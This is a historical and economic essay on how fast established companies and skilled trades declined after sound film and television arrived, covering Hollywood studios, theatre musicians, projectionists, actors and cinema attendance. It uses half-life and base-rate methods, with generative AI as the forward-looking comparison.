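# How fast established companies and skills fell in past media transitions, and what that implies for AI

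## What counts as an incumbent falling, and how to time it

Sound film, television, digital photography and streaming each gave people a new way to get something they already paid for: a film, an evening's entertainment, a family snapshot, a song. Each also threatened the companies and skilled workers who supplied the older version. Since 2022, people have often looked to these four transitions for hints about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. In each case, the practical question is how long the old medium's companies and workers have left once the new one arrives.

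How fast an incumbent fell depends a good deal on what one means by falling. A product can decline, a company can fail and a skill can lose its market value, and these need not happen together, though people who retell these histories tend to treat them as a single event. When Steve Jobs announced that Apple would no longer support Adobe Flash, a popular set of tools for making internet applications, demand for Flash work dropped steeply, but Adobe carried on. *The Death of a Technical Skill*, a study of an online job platform, found no evidence that pay for Flash work fell there, which it attributes to many developers quickly moving to other skills.

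### The start years

Here, an incumbent is a company that held a leading position in the old medium when the new one arrived. Timing how incumbents fall requires an arrival date for the new medium and fixed later dates for checking which of them remain.

| Transition | Start year | 10-year check | 15-year check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound film | 1927 | 1937 | 1942 |
| Television | 1948 | 1958 | 1963 |
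| Digital photography | 1999 | 2009 | 2014 |
| Digital music | 1999 | 2009 | 2014 |
| Streaming video | 2007 | 2017 | 2022 |
| Generative AI | 2022 | 2032 | 2037 |

Streaming has two rows because file sharing disrupted the record business eight years before Netflix, then a DVD-by-post rental company, began streaming films.

None of these dates marks an invention. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, which would give the company 37 years' warning before it filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Counting from 1999, roughly when digital cameras began to reach ordinary buyers, it had 13. The timing of the checks is also a convention. A company that closes in the eleventh year of a transition passes the first check and fails the second, but it would fail both if the start year were set two years later. For generative AI, both checks are still in the future, so any statement about which companies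 it will have displaced by then is a forecast.

### Products

Adoption speed is the number of years a new product takes to go from a small share of users or output to a majority. The share measured depends on the medium, such as the share of households that own a television or the share of new films with sound. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor examine why some new technologies replace old ones quickly while others take decades. They argue that a new technology spreads slowly if the other products and services it depends on are not ready, and even more slowly if the old technology can still improve with help from its own suppliers.

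An old product can decline slowly even when people adopt its replacement quickly, because a household can buy the new product and keep paying for the old one. Decline is therefore usually measured separately, by its half-life, which is the time it takes for sales or use of the old product to fall by half, assuming a constant rate of decline.

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(S0/St)

If sales shrink by the same proportion every year, they decay exponentially, so St = S0 × e^(−λt), where S0 is sales at the beginning, St is sales t years later, and λ is the rate of decline. Rearranging gives λ = ln(S0/St)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. Sales fall to half their starting level after ln 2/λ years.

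If a product's sales fall from 100 to 25 in six years, they have halved twice, so the half-life is three years. The formula gives the same result: 6 × 0.693 / 1.386 = 3.

Sales seldom fall at a constant rate, so the half-life depends on the period measured. If the same product had held at 100 for four years and then dropped to 25 over the next two, the formula would give a half-life of three years for the whole period but only one year for the last two. The first figure is more useful to someone planning at the start year, and the second to someone whose sales have already begun to fall. A half-life means little without its start and end dates. It also matters whether sales are measured in units or money, because prices change too.

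### Companies, and how often they end anyway

At each check, an incumbent counts as independent if it still runs as its own company, absorbed if its business continues under another owner, and closed if its business has stopped. These labels are coarse. A company that emerges from bankruptcy under its own name at a tenth of its former size counts as independent, and one that sold itself at the top of the market counts as absorbed, though its shareholders may have done very well.

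In any media transition, some of the incumbents that disappear would have disappeared anyway. Estimating how many requires the hazard rate, the chance that a company or a career ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) estimated this rate for more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It found the rate roughly constant with age, so an old company was about as likely to disappear in the coming year as a young one.

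A constant hazard rate converts to a half-life by the same arithmetic as for sales. Their main estimate of the half-life is about ten years, which means a hazard of about 7% a year. Their estimates range from 7 to 12 years, but the lowest is surely too low because its method leaves out every company still alive when the data stopped.

In these data, a company disappears when it stops reporting sales, which usually doesn't mean it collapsed. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of disappearances, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Counting every disappearance as a failure would therefore greatly overstate the damage.

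Large companies seem to last much longer. *On the Mortality of Companies* reports that 53 of the 1984 members of the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange, were missing from the 2021 list. With 47 of 100 companies remaining after 37 years, the half-life formula gives about 34 years. This figure is rough because the study does not separate takeovers from bankruptcies, and a company can leave the index by shrinking and still be in business.

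The two studies imply very different losses at the 10-year and 15-year checks. At the North American rate, half of any group of listed companies will have disappeared after 10 years and nearly two-thirds after 15, even without a new medium. At the British rate, the losses are about 18% and 26%. Each figure is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Here, using all listed companies as the reference class instead of the largest ones makes the 10-year base rate almost three times as high.

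The British group is probably the closer match for the leading film studios or record labels, since Daepp and colleagues also found that companies that were larger when they first entered the data lasted longer. If so, a transition in which half the leading companies fell within ten years was unusual, since one in six would be expected to fall in that time anyway.

The four media transitions are a reference class too. They belong together because in each, a new technology changed how the public got its pictures, music or entertainment, and the leading companies are easy to name and left good records. They also involve the kinds of work that generative AI now produces, though four cases is a small sample.

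### Skills

Skill obsolescence is the loss of a skill's market value because a new product no longer needs it. Pay alone can be a misleading measure, as in the Flash case, where pay held up because so many people left. A second measure, such as the number of people still in the trade or the rate at which they leave it (the hazard rate), can reveal a loss of value that pay doesn't show. If one in twenty members of a trade leaves in a normal year and one in four does after a new product arrives, the skill has lost value even if those who stay earn what they did before.

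Leaving was also unusually easy for Flash developers. *The Death of a Technical Skill* attributes the quick adjustment partly to younger developers having other skills to fall back on, and partly to the experience that had been some of the reward for Flash work. Once that experience had less long-run value, Flash jobs became less attractive at the same wage. There is no reason to expect as easy an adjustment for a late-career specialist who has no second trade and few working years left to use a new one.

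Recessions and wars also affect pay and employment, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall the new medium caused. Where a technology reached some places before others, economists can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that received it with the change in places that had not yet received it. Suppose performers' earnings fell by 12% in towns that had just got a television station and by 4% in towns still waiting for one. The estimated effect of television is then a fall of 8 percentage points, provided that earnings in both groups of towns would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

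### Why some incumbents keep their position

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, the economist David Teece explains why inventors so often lose the profits from their inventions to others. His explanation rests on complementary assets, the things a seller needs besides the technology itself, such as distribution, a catalogue or a brand. If rivals can easily copy a technology, they compete on price and volume once one design becomes standard, and the profits tend to go to whoever controls the complementary assets that are hard to get. Anyone with the money can get generic assets, such as the general-purpose equipment that makes running shoes, but specialized assets are harder to get because they require large investments that are worth little if the new product fails.

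Teece's main example is EMI, a British electronics and record company that invented the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973 and left the business within eight years. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complex machine, which General Electric could provide but EMI could not. In 1979 an EMI engineer shared the Nobel Prize for the scanner, and Thorn Electrical Industries rescued the company by taking it over. The argument is encouraging for incumbents in an old medium, because they may be late with the new technology and still own the cinemas, shops or catalogue that newcomers need.

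Also in 1986, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson sorted major technical changes by their effect on what existing companies know how to do. Competence-enhancing changes "build on existing know-how within a product class", while competence-destroying ones "require new skills, abilities and knowledge", as quoted in Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005). According to AcaWiki's summary of the 1986 paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they tested the idea on airlines, cement and minicomputers. The results supported their prediction that competence-enhancing changes entrench established companies and competence-destroying ones let newcomers in. Established companies left the industry under both, so a list of departures isn't enough to tell which kind of change took place. The airlines went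 through no competence-destroying change, so only cement and minicomputers could test that half of the prediction.

Rothaermel and Hill tracked established companies over a 26-year period in four industries that had each gone through a competence-destroying change. Where newcomers could sell the new technology with generic assets, the established companies as a group did worse after the change, but where selling it required specialized assets, they did better than before, even though their technical knowledge had lost its value.

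Electronic calculators required different engineering, needed no repair service and sold through ordinary office-equipment shops, so the makers of electromechanical calculators had nothing to offer the new companies. Pharmaceutical companies were better placed when biotechnology arrived, because the start-ups needed their help to bring drugs to market and formed alliances with them. Money helped established companies most in cases like calculators, where newcomers did not need them but could still be bought. These findings concern performance rather than survival, but the two are plausibly linked. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990 and found that specialized complementary assets played a crucial role in protecting incumbents whose technical skills had become obsolete.

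*From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a later study of cancer drug research, argues that we should ask both whether a change destroyed the old competence and whether established companies could get access to the new one. This seems right, and it helps explain why companies hit by the same change can fare so differently.

The other study concerns changes that leave a company's knowledge useful but devalue the assets it needs to make money from that knowledge. *Responding to Complementary-Asset Discontinuities* (Cozzolino and Verona, 2022) followed six Italian newspapers from 1995 to 2019. The internet took away the value of the presses, the delivery network and the advertising sales force, which newspapers had relied on to make money from good journalism, but it did not make reporting or editing obsolete. According to a figure the paper cites, newspapers in the United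 States in 2011 lost ten dollars in print for each dollar they gained online. A newspaper in that position could have a newsroom as skilled as ever and no obvious way to pay for it.

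## Sound film, 1926–1931: studios, theatres, musicians and actors

Hollywood's leading studios were better placed in 1927 than those newspapers would be in the 1990s. Talking pictures still needed stars, a sales network and big-city cinemas to open in, and the studios already had all three. They lacked only the technology to record speech and play it back to a full cinema, which the telephone and radio companies were willing to sell them. Sound was a much greater danger to the musicians who accompanied silent films and to the owners of small cinemas.

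### From experiment to standard

Warner Bros., then a second-rank studio, was the first to move into sound. In August 1926 it released *Don Juan* with a recorded score, using Vitaphone, a system that played a disc in step with the projector. Fox used Movietone, which carried the sound on the film strip, for talking newsreels that were popular but lost money. In October 1927 Warner Bros. released *The Jazz Singer*, in which the stage star Al Jolson sang and spoke a little. Few cinemas could play it with sound. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) counted only 140 sound machines in use nationwide in August 1927.

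The other large producers had agreed to wait until they could settle on a common system. In May 1928 most of them chose the one made by Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, and signed licences with its subsidiary Electrical Research Products, Inc. (ERPI). *The New Entertainment Vitamin, 1928–1929*, a chapter of the film historian Donald Crafton's *The Talkies* (1997), describes how the studios rushed to decide what to do with the next season's films, which they were already selling to cinemas sight unseen. The studios announced that 200 would have sound of some kind, which often meant a silent film with a recorded score or a few talking scenes added.

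The best evidence that talking features would be profitable came after the contracts. *Lights of New York*, the first all-talking feature, opened in July 1928, and Jolson's *The Singing Fool* followed in September. Crafton credits these two films, rather than *The Jazz Singer*, with proving to producers and cinema owners that a sound feature could make millions.

Warner Bros. used its lead in sound to acquire theatres and a rival studio, as Crafton recounts in *Boom to Bust*. In September 1928 it bought the Stanley chain of 270 theatres, and it soon gained control of First National, a major producer with a large studio at Burbank. First National had been the first major to commit publicly to a sound system, but choosing the right technology early did not keep it independent. Warner Bros. kept the First National name on some films and ran the two studios as one.

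The radio company RCA made a rival system, Photophone, but had no large studio to use it. In 1928 RCA backed the merger of a small studio, FBO, with a chain of vaudeville theatres. The new company, RKO, had assets of $117.8 million by the end of its 1930 financial year.

### How fast silent films disappeared

Stephen Follows, who writes about film data, checked about 175,000 feature films released between 1900 and 2023 for any sound synchronised to the picture. In the United States, 2.3% of the films of 1927 had some. The share was 71.8% in 1929 and 96.9% in 1930, which puts the adoption speed at about two years. Over the three years the silent share fell from 97.7% to 3.1%, and the half-life formula gives:

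half-life = 3 × ln 2 / ln(97.7 / 3.1) ≈ 0.6 years

That is about seven months, but the pace varied widely. The half-life was 1.1 years over 1927 to 1929 and under four months over the last year alone.

These figures slightly overstate how common talkies were, because Follows counts a film as having sound if any part of it does, even a silent drama with a recorded score. They also cover titles rather than what people saw. Fox offered each film of the 1928–29 season in three versions, one of them fully silent, and in much of the country cinemas could play only the silent version.

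Theatres converted to sound much more slowly. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, except the July 1929 figure, which is from a trade census that Crafton reports in *Exhibition*. The shares assume a constant total of about 22,000 theatres.

| Date | Theatres with sound | Share of all theatres |
|---|---|---|
| August 1927 | 140 | under 1% |
| January 1929 | 1,300 | 6% |
| July 1929 | 5,251 | 24% |
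| January 1931 | 13,128 | 60% |

By the same formula, the half-life of the silent theatre was about 2.6 years, more than four times that of the silent film. Still, talkies reached small places early. In July 1929, 63% of sound-equipped theatres were in towns of under 100,000 people, and Crafton reckons that by the end of the year most middle-class Americans lived within driving distance of a theatre with sound.

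Follows finds that sound films became a majority of Japan's output only in 1941, 14 years after the start year used here, compared with two years in the United States. Lack of access to sound equipment can't fully explain the delay. According to Harry Geduld's history *The Birth of the Talkies*, two Tokyo theatres were equipped for sound by mid-1929, with *The Jazz Singer* as the first attraction, and Japanese studios were planning their own talkies by the end of that year. The American industry probably switched faster in good part because of how it was organised.

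### Why it went so quickly

Only the heads of a handful of studios had to agree to the switch to sound. Once they had ordered it, nearly all new American films would have sound within a season or two, because studios made new films every year.

Studios owned less than a fifth of the country's theatres, though these included many of the grandest city houses. Their six chains held about 3,800 theatres, and the largest, Paramount's, had 1,500. In studio-owned theatres, one company chose both the films and the equipment needed to show them. The delay that Adner and Kapoor describe, in which a new technology is held up until the things it depends on are ready, was therefore short.

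The studios could also pressure independent cinema owners. Albert Warner told cinemas without sound that if the market consisted of sound pictures, they would have to run them "minus the sound". When the studios later stopped making silent prints, independent owners had to borrow money for sound equipment, sell to a chain or close. In two weeks of March 1929, seven months before the stock market crash, 313 theatres shut. Around Battle Creek, Michigan, farmers with cars and good roads left their local cinemas for the talkies in the city.

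Large theatres also saved money by switching to sound. Allegro's *Music History* (2010), a New York musicians' union's retelling of research by the historian Robin Kelley, gives the price of sound equipment as $9,000 to $15,000 and the cost of a 15-piece orchestra as close to $50,000 a year. A theatre that dismissed such an orchestra recovered the price of the equipment in two to four months. A small theatre with one pianist on $40 a week, the pay of a player in one of the Bureau's case histories, would have needed four to seven years. Even a cheaper system backed by Warner Bros., at $2,500 to $3,500, would have taken that theatre more than a year to pay off. This largely explains why theatres lagged behind films, and why small theatres converted last.

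Audiences wanted sound as well. Nicholas Schenck, who ran MGM's parent company Loew's, complained in December 1928 of "hysteria on the part of exhibitors" who saw fortunes in talkies. Crafton treats the remark as evidence that demand came from the public through the cinemas, rather than from the studios. The timing was lucky too, because credit was easy in 1928 and 1929 and the studios and larger theatres had installed most of their equipment before profits ran out. A conversion that began in 1931 would surely have gone more slowly.

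### What the executives expected

The people who made these decisions did not foresee the results. Joseph Schenck, Nicholas's brother and the head of United Artists, predicted in the summer of 1928 that the fad for talking pictures would last four or five months. United Artists then built a soundstage, supposedly the largest in Hollywood, that included a permanent theatre with a pipe organ, the instrument used to accompany silent films. Even Warner Bros. had a rule for a time that only three-quarters of each film should have dialogue.

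Even those who had accepted sound expected silent films to continue beside it. Fox announced in March 1929 that it had made its last silent film, yet in February 1930 it was still planning a silent negative of every picture for the coming season. Crafton writes in *The Great Ninety Per Cent* that before 1928 no one thought all-sound production would mean the end of silents, and that some executives were still counting on dual versions in 1929. They also expected talkies to be cheaper to make, because casts would be smaller and low-cost Broadway actors would replace expensive film stars. But Will Hays, the industry's chief lobbyist, reported that running the film business cost 22.5% more in 1929 than in 1928.

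Crafton concludes that the transition resembled "an experiment that produced unexpected results". The evidence supports him, and some of the surprises were good. In July 1929 Winfield Sheehan, Fox's general manager, said that the $50 million Hollywood had spent on sound might take up to ten years to start paying off. But film company profits rose by 160.6% that year. Many in the business then became too optimistic and decided that talkies had made it depression-proof.

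### Which producers survived

Choosing the leading producers of 1927 is partly a matter of judgement. The table lists eight well-known companies, though Warner Bros. and Pathé were much smaller than Paramount or Loew's.

| Producer | 1937 | 1942 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramount | Independent | Independent | Receivership, then reorganisation in 1935 |
| Loew's (MGM) | Independent | Independent | Fox bought control in 1929; a court undid the purchase in 1931 |
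| First National | Absorbed | Absorbed | Warner Bros. took control in 1928 |
| Fox | Absorbed | Absorbed | Merger with Twentieth Century Pictures in 1935 |
| Universal | Independent | Independent | Founding family lost control in 1936 |
| United Artists | Independent | Independent | No change of status |
| Warner Bros. | Independent | Independent | Avoided receivership by selling theatres and refinancing |
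| Pathé | Absorbed | Absorbed | RKO bought its business in 1931 |

Five of the eight were still independent at both checks, and none had closed. Counting the merged company, Twentieth Century-Fox, as a continuation of Fox would make six survivors. One or two of the eight would have disappeared within ten years anyway at the rate for the largest British companies, and four at the rate for all listed North American companies. A loss of two or three is therefore unremarkable. With only eight companies, reclassifying one changes the survival rate by 12.5 percentage points.

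The Depression, which followed the crash of October 1929, caused most of the dramatic failures of these years. Sound had made the studios richer. In the first quarter of 1930, profits at the six top film and theatre companies were up 85.4%, while those in an index of 306 industrial companies were down 18.5%. Attendance fell that summer, and the companies that had borrowed to buy theatres were soon in trouble. In 1932 Fox's theatre company became insolvent and went into receivership, meaning a court put someone else in charge. RKO followed in January 1933, as did Paramount, which had the biggest theatre chain. RKO emerged in 1940 and lasted until the 1950s, but it was too new to count as an incumbent in 1927.

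Debt explains this pattern better than any difficulty in making talkies. Loew's kept to about 150 big-city theatres, and the historian Douglas Gomery, cited by Crafton, notes that MGM made a profit even in the leanest years. Columbia, a small studio with no theatres and little debt, made $1 million in 1930. Warner Bros. avoided receivership, but it sold 300 of its 700 theatres and lost heavily for much of the decade.

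The two causes are hard to separate completely because sound helped create the debt. Studios bought theatres partly to secure outlets for their new product, with loans that the talkie boom made easy to get. In the clearest example, William Fox bought control of Loew's in February 1929, using $15 million borrowed from AT&T. After the crash he faced about $45 million in loans due within sixty days and an antitrust suit from the Justice Department. He had been among the first to bet on sound, but he sold out in April 1930. Pathé also moved to all-talking production ahead of most rivals, but it was short of stars, and by January 1931 its shareholders had to choose between RKO's $5 million offer and receivership.

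### Theatre musicians

By 1926 about 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas, a fifth of the membership of the American Federation of Musicians, the main musicians' union. Sound films came with a recorded score, so cinemas no longer needed most of these musicians.

The best count of the losses comes from a levy of 2% of earnings that the Federation required its members to pay into a defence fund. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used the number of payers to track employment in theatres. The number of theatre musicians who paid fell from 19,780 in the financial year 1928–29 to 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31. The Bureau put the two-year loss at 9,885, though its own figures subtract to 9,985. Either number is about half of the 1928–29 total, which implies a half-life of about two years for the occupation.

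The first musicians to lose their jobs were mainly those in ordinary picture houses, which had employed one to seven each. The most luxurious theatres kept orchestras of 50 to 75 for the concert and the live acts, and theatres that mixed films with vaudeville also kept theirs. When attendance fell, managers cut the vaudeville to save money, and the musicians who had played for it lost their jobs too. The damage was probably greater than the levy indicates, because most small-town musicians did not belong to a union.

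To separate the effect of sound from that of the Depression, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) studied Washington, D.C., where every cinema had sound and which it believed the slump had hurt less than any other city of its size. In theatres for white audiences, 108 musicians had lost their jobs, 60% of the total. In theatres for Black audiences, 21 had, or 91%. This is good evidence that the talkies alone could remove more than half of the jobs, although there was no comparable city without sound to allow a difference-in-differences estimate.

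Other estimates from the time vary widely. Joseph Weber, the Federation's president, said in August 1928 that the union had lost only about 350 jobs nationally. Crafton reports in *Labor Troubles* that as many as 2,600 theatre musicians were looking for work by the end of that year. In 1929 the Federation spoke of 3,000 unemployed, while another group, the Musical Mutual Protective Union, claimed 35,000 when it tried to organise a march in New York. That is more musicians than had ever worked in cinemas at one time, so it can't be a count of jobs lost to sound. Later that year, according to Time's *Weber v. Robots*, Weber's estimate had reached 10,000. By then he was asking the public for support, which gave him more reason to stress the losses than when he was calming his members. British figures were no clearer. In Hansard (1931), the record of parliamentary debates, the Minister of Labour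 gives a total of 4,478 unemployed musicians and admits that she cannot tell how many were out of work because of the talkies.

The union fought first with strikes. In St. Louis in 1927 it won seven weeks of full pay for musicians who had nothing to play, and one theatre later paid seven players a week's wages for two or three minutes of music between films. Strikes followed in 1928 in Des Moines, Omaha and Chicago, where 700 musicians picketed. Some disputes turned violent, with a bomb at a theatre in East St. Louis and dynamite at three in Seattle. By August the union had renegotiated half of its 300 contracts, mostly at the old rate of pay but with smaller orchestras. A lawsuit in San Francisco sought to stop cinemas from using sound equipment unless they also employed musicians, but it failed.

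The Federation then spent part of the levy, which had raised $1.5 million by the end of 1928, on advertisements in about 600 newspapers. One showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The union also set up a Music Defense League to recruit the public and persuade independent theatre managers to bring back their orchestras.

The musicians' advertising campaign relied on audiences missing live accompaniment, and they did not. Weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. Live accompaniment had varied from one theatre to the next, while a recorded score gave small-town audiences the same performance as city ones. The musicians also disagreed. The Los Angeles branch welcomed sound because it expected work in the studios, and the New York branch doubted the advertising from the start.

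Above all, striking gave the musicians little bargaining power, because a cinema showing talkies could run without them. In 1936 the New York branch tried again with a mass meeting of nearly 5,000 people, a boycott and pickets around the city. The branch called off the strike in July 1937 after failing to win over the national union, which opposed a ban on recording.

There was little new work for musicians. By Weber's estimates, about 250 people played in Hollywood's studio orchestras in 1930 and 500 to 600 made a living in radio, fewer than one for every ten theatre jobs lost. The Bureau's case histories include a 56-year-old player who knew no other trade and was living off his savings, and a pianist who had taken a civil service examination in the hope of becoming a translator. The songwriters whom the studios hired during the craze for musicals did much better than the theatre musicians.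 So did the Flash developers of the 2010s, who mostly had other skills to sell.

### Projectionists

Talkies made projectionists more valuable in the same theatres where musicians were losing work. Early sound systems were unreliable, and the projectionist had to keep the disc in step with the picture and adjust the volume from scene to scene. Many union contracts required two licensed operators in place of one man and a boy helper. In New York in 1931, operators earned from $85 a week to $150 or more, while the small-theatre pianist had been earning $40. Projectionists also had the bargaining power that musicians had lost, because theatres could not show films without them.

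It is less clear that sound created many more jobs for projectionists. Membership of the union that included them grew from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to sound. The big theatre chains told the Bureau that they had hired more projectionists than the 10,000 or so musicians who had gone. But the union had gained only about 7,700 members across all its trades, and in Washington the number of projectionists had hardly changed. In any case, the new projectionists were not former theatre musicians, and the unions had no arrangement for moving people from one trade to the other.

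The gain in pay did not last. When the first sound contracts began to run out in August 1930, New York's projectionists accepted a 25% cut over two years, partly because of the slump and partly because the equipment had improved. Theatres were giving up discs, breakdowns became rarer, and by April 1931 the studios were sending out prints with a uniform sound level, so operators no longer needed written volume cues. Much of the skill that had earned projectionists higher pay was coping with the faults of a new technology, and it lost value as engineers fixed those faults.

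### Actors

Sound is best known for ending the careers of silent stars whose voices disappointed. The preview audience laughed at John Gilbert, a leading romantic star, in his first talkie in 1929, and his career never recovered. Geduld finds that stars also declined for other reasons. Clara Bow, Mary Pickford and Colleen Moore had adequate voices and began well in talkies, but their styles went out of fashion. Buster Keaton and Harold Lloyd lost ground to verbal comedy, and some foreign actors, such as Vilma Banky and Pola Negri, could not overcome their accents. Geduld calls it a myth that most silent stars declined. Gary Cooper, Joan Crawford and Ronald Colman became more popular, and Myrna Loy and William Powell did far better than before.

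Lists of stars can't show whether actors in general suffered, or whether these careers would have ended anyway. *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* (Hanssen, 2020) addresses both questions by comparing the rate at which careers ended in the silent era, the transition and the sound era, using data on nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. Career endings rose substantially during the transition, among minor players as well as stars.

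In an earlier working paper, Hanssen estimated that the hazard was 30% to 50% lower in the silent era than during the transition, but only 10% lower in the sound era. The published abstract repeats the findings without the percentages. Taken at face value, the percentages mean that an acting career in the 1930s was between 29% and 80% more likely to end in any given year than one in the silent era. The risk peaked during the transition, and most of the increase persisted afterwards.

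This is compatible with Geduld's point that most stars survived. If one actor in ten left films in a normal silent year, the figure for a transition year would be 14% to 20% under the working paper's range. After three such years, 51% to 63% of the actors would still be working. That is a majority, but it is a serious loss for the profession compared with the 73% who would remain at the old rate.

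Comparing eras cannot fully isolate the effect of sound. The whole American industry changed over within about two years, which left no unaffected group of film actors to compare against, and the sound era overlapped with the Depression. Some of the lasting rise in risk may come from the slump, when the major studios' output fell to a 15-year low. Turnover was higher, but Hanssen calculates that the number of actors cast in feature films also rose substantially in the sound era, partly because sound increased the demand for films. Many of the newcomers came from the stage. Actors' Equity, the stage actors' union, counted 2,800 people the studios had brought in for the talkies.

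Equity tried to use the influx to organise Hollywood. In June 1929 it called for a slowdown and threatened a strike for a 48-hour week and union-only casts. Actors had reason to complain about their hours. Bessie Love, who starred in MGM's *The Broadway Melody*, remembered being on set from nine in the morning until nine or ten at night. But prominent actors such as John Gilbert and Ethel Barrymore spoke out against the strike, the studios had plenty of other actors to hire, and the campaign collapsed.

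Growth in casting did not help the extras who had filled the crowds in silent films, because early talkies had smaller casts and fewer crowd scenes. Extras hired through Central Casting, the studios' joint agency, together earned $333,000 less in 1928 than in 1927. By 1930 the agency had 17,541 people registered and work for about 800 of them a day, at $9.13 each.

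## Television, 1946–1965: cinemas, film studios, radio and newspapers

Hollywood had bought its way into sound, but buying into television was much harder. Television kept audiences at home, and the radio networks were best placed to run it. American cinemas lost about three-quarters of their audience between 1946 and 1963. Yet most of the leading film companies of 1948 were still independent in 1963, and several earned a good part of their income from television.

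### How fast households bought sets

Nearly 90% of American households had a television in 1960, not 65% as some accounts say. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that more than 46 million of the country's 53 million occupied homes had a set that year, or 87%. The same page dates the 65% figure to 1960 in one passage and to 1955 in another.

The yearly figures below come from the Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003), which took them from the Television Bureau of Advertising (TVB), a trade body. They match the Nielsen audience figures for 1950, 1955, 1960 and 1965 in TVB's current table, *National Television Penetration Trends* (2022).

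| January | Households with a set | January | Households with a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 9.0% | 1958 | 83.2% |
| 1951 | 23.5% | 1959 | 85.9% |
| 1952 | 34.2% | 1960 | 87.1% |
| 1953 | 44.7% | 1961 | 88.8% |
| 1954 | 55.7% | 1962 | 90.0% |
| 1955 | 64.5% | 1963 | 91.3% |
| 1956 | 71.8% | 1964 | 92.3% |
| 1957 | 78.6% | 1965 | 92.6% |

All three figures for 1950 can be roughly right, because the share of homes with a television was rising by ten points a year and the month of the count matters. The April census found sets in 5 million homes, about 12% of the total, and the trade estimates in the Early Television Museum's *Estimated U.S. TV Sets and Stations* put the share at 25.3% by that December.

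In 1948, the start year, only 172,000 households had a set, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*. Ownership passed half of households during 1953, so adoption took between five and six years, compared with two for sound in American films. That was still very fast for something each household had to buy for itself. The film historian Douglas Gomery recalls that a set cost $500 in 1950, when few of his friends' families had one.

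### The licensing freeze

Television might have spread faster if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had not stopped granting new licences on 30 September 1948. It could not yet prevent stations from interfering with one another. It expected the pause to last six months, but the pause lasted until 14 April 1952, by which time more than 700 applications had come in.

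During the freeze, stations that already had a licence could still go on the air, which brought the total to 108. Only 24 cities had two or more stations, and Denver and Austin had none. The number of sets still grew from a quarter of a million to 17 million, because people within range of a station kept buying them. By January 1954 the country had 354 stations.

The freeze helped economists measure the effects of television. Television normally reached large, rich cities first, so a simple comparison of places with and without it would confuse its effects with those of size and wealth. But the freeze interrupted licensing for mid-sized cities, and whether one of them got television in 1949 or 1953 depended largely on whether its licence had come through in time. Matthew Gentzkow used this accident of timing in 2006 to study voter turnout, and Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson used it in *Media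 Competition and News Diets* (2020) to study newspapers.

### Why Americans stopped going to the cinema

Cinema attendance in the United States peaked in 1946. By Gomery's account, it fell by about three quarters over the next 17 years, a half-life of about eight and a half years. Frederic Stuart compared box-office receipts and cinema closures state by state and attributed 80% of the fall between 1948 and 1956 to television.

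In a 1991 essay, Gomery argues that cinemas lost their audience to the suburbs and the baby boom, and that television was blamed because it was the obvious explanation. Attendance began to fall in 1946 and fell most steeply in the late 1940s, before most families had a television. About a million people a year were moving to the suburbs then, and home ownership rose by nearly 50% between 1945 and 1950. The best cinemas were downtown, where there was nowhere to park, and no streetcar ran there from the new suburbs. Americans were also marrying younger and having children sooner, and the well-off, educated couples who had been Hollywood's best customers were having the most children.

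The success of drive-in cinemas supports his view. There were fewer than 100 in 1946 and more than 3,000 ten years later, and by 1960 they took a quarter of the money Americans spent at the cinema. Evidently many suburban families would still pay to see a film if they could bring the children and watch from the car.

Gomery's dates for television are less reliable. He says there were one million sets in 1950, which is about right for 1949, but the census counted five times as many homes with a set in April 1950. He also says that large numbers of sets began to appear in living rooms only in 1954 and 1955, but 45% of households already had one by January 1953.

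His argument is strongest for the first two years. In 1947 only 14,000 homes had a television, fewer than there were cinemas, so television can't have caused that year's fall. Stuart's estimate starts in 1948, so it doesn't depend on 1947. The main disagreement is about the years from about 1949, when television ownership was rising quickly. Stuart's method also has a weakness here, because if the states that got television early were also the ones where suburbs grew fastest, it would attribute to television some of the fall that suburban growth caused.

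Maltby (1983), in *Mixed Economies*, a chapter on the post-war film industry, accepts that television was the main reason attendance fell between 1947 and 1962, but thinks it would have fallen somewhat from its 1946 peak anyway. He also distrusts closures as evidence, because most of the roughly 4,120 cinemas that closed in the decade after 1946 were small neighbourhood houses that showed films late in their run and were already in decline. In 1951 the 8,000 smallest cinemas brought in only 20% of distributors' domestic rental income.

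### The same question in Britain

Britain adopted television without the rapid move to the suburbs that took place in the United States. *Not going out* (Scott, 2023) uses tax records to track each kind of British entertainment venue through the 1950s. In 1950, cinemas took 70% of spending on admission to commercial entertainment, and Britons went to the cinema 28 times a year on average, more often than Americans. By 1960, admissions had fallen to 36.9% of their 1950 level, a half-life of about seven years.

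The decline behind the ten-year figure sped up sharply. The half-life of cinema admissions fell from 21 years between 1950 and 1955, when mostly better-off households had television, to about four years between 1955 and 1960, when working-class households, the core of the cinema audience, were getting sets.

Some British writers also blame the growth of the suburbs for cinema's decline, but Scott argues convincingly against this. Builders put up 3.79 million houses in England and Wales between 1925 and 1938, when cinema was expanding, and 3.51 million between 1947 and 1960. Much of the later public housing was also closer to town centres. Scott accepts that the suburbs are a better explanation in the United States, where people moved much further out.

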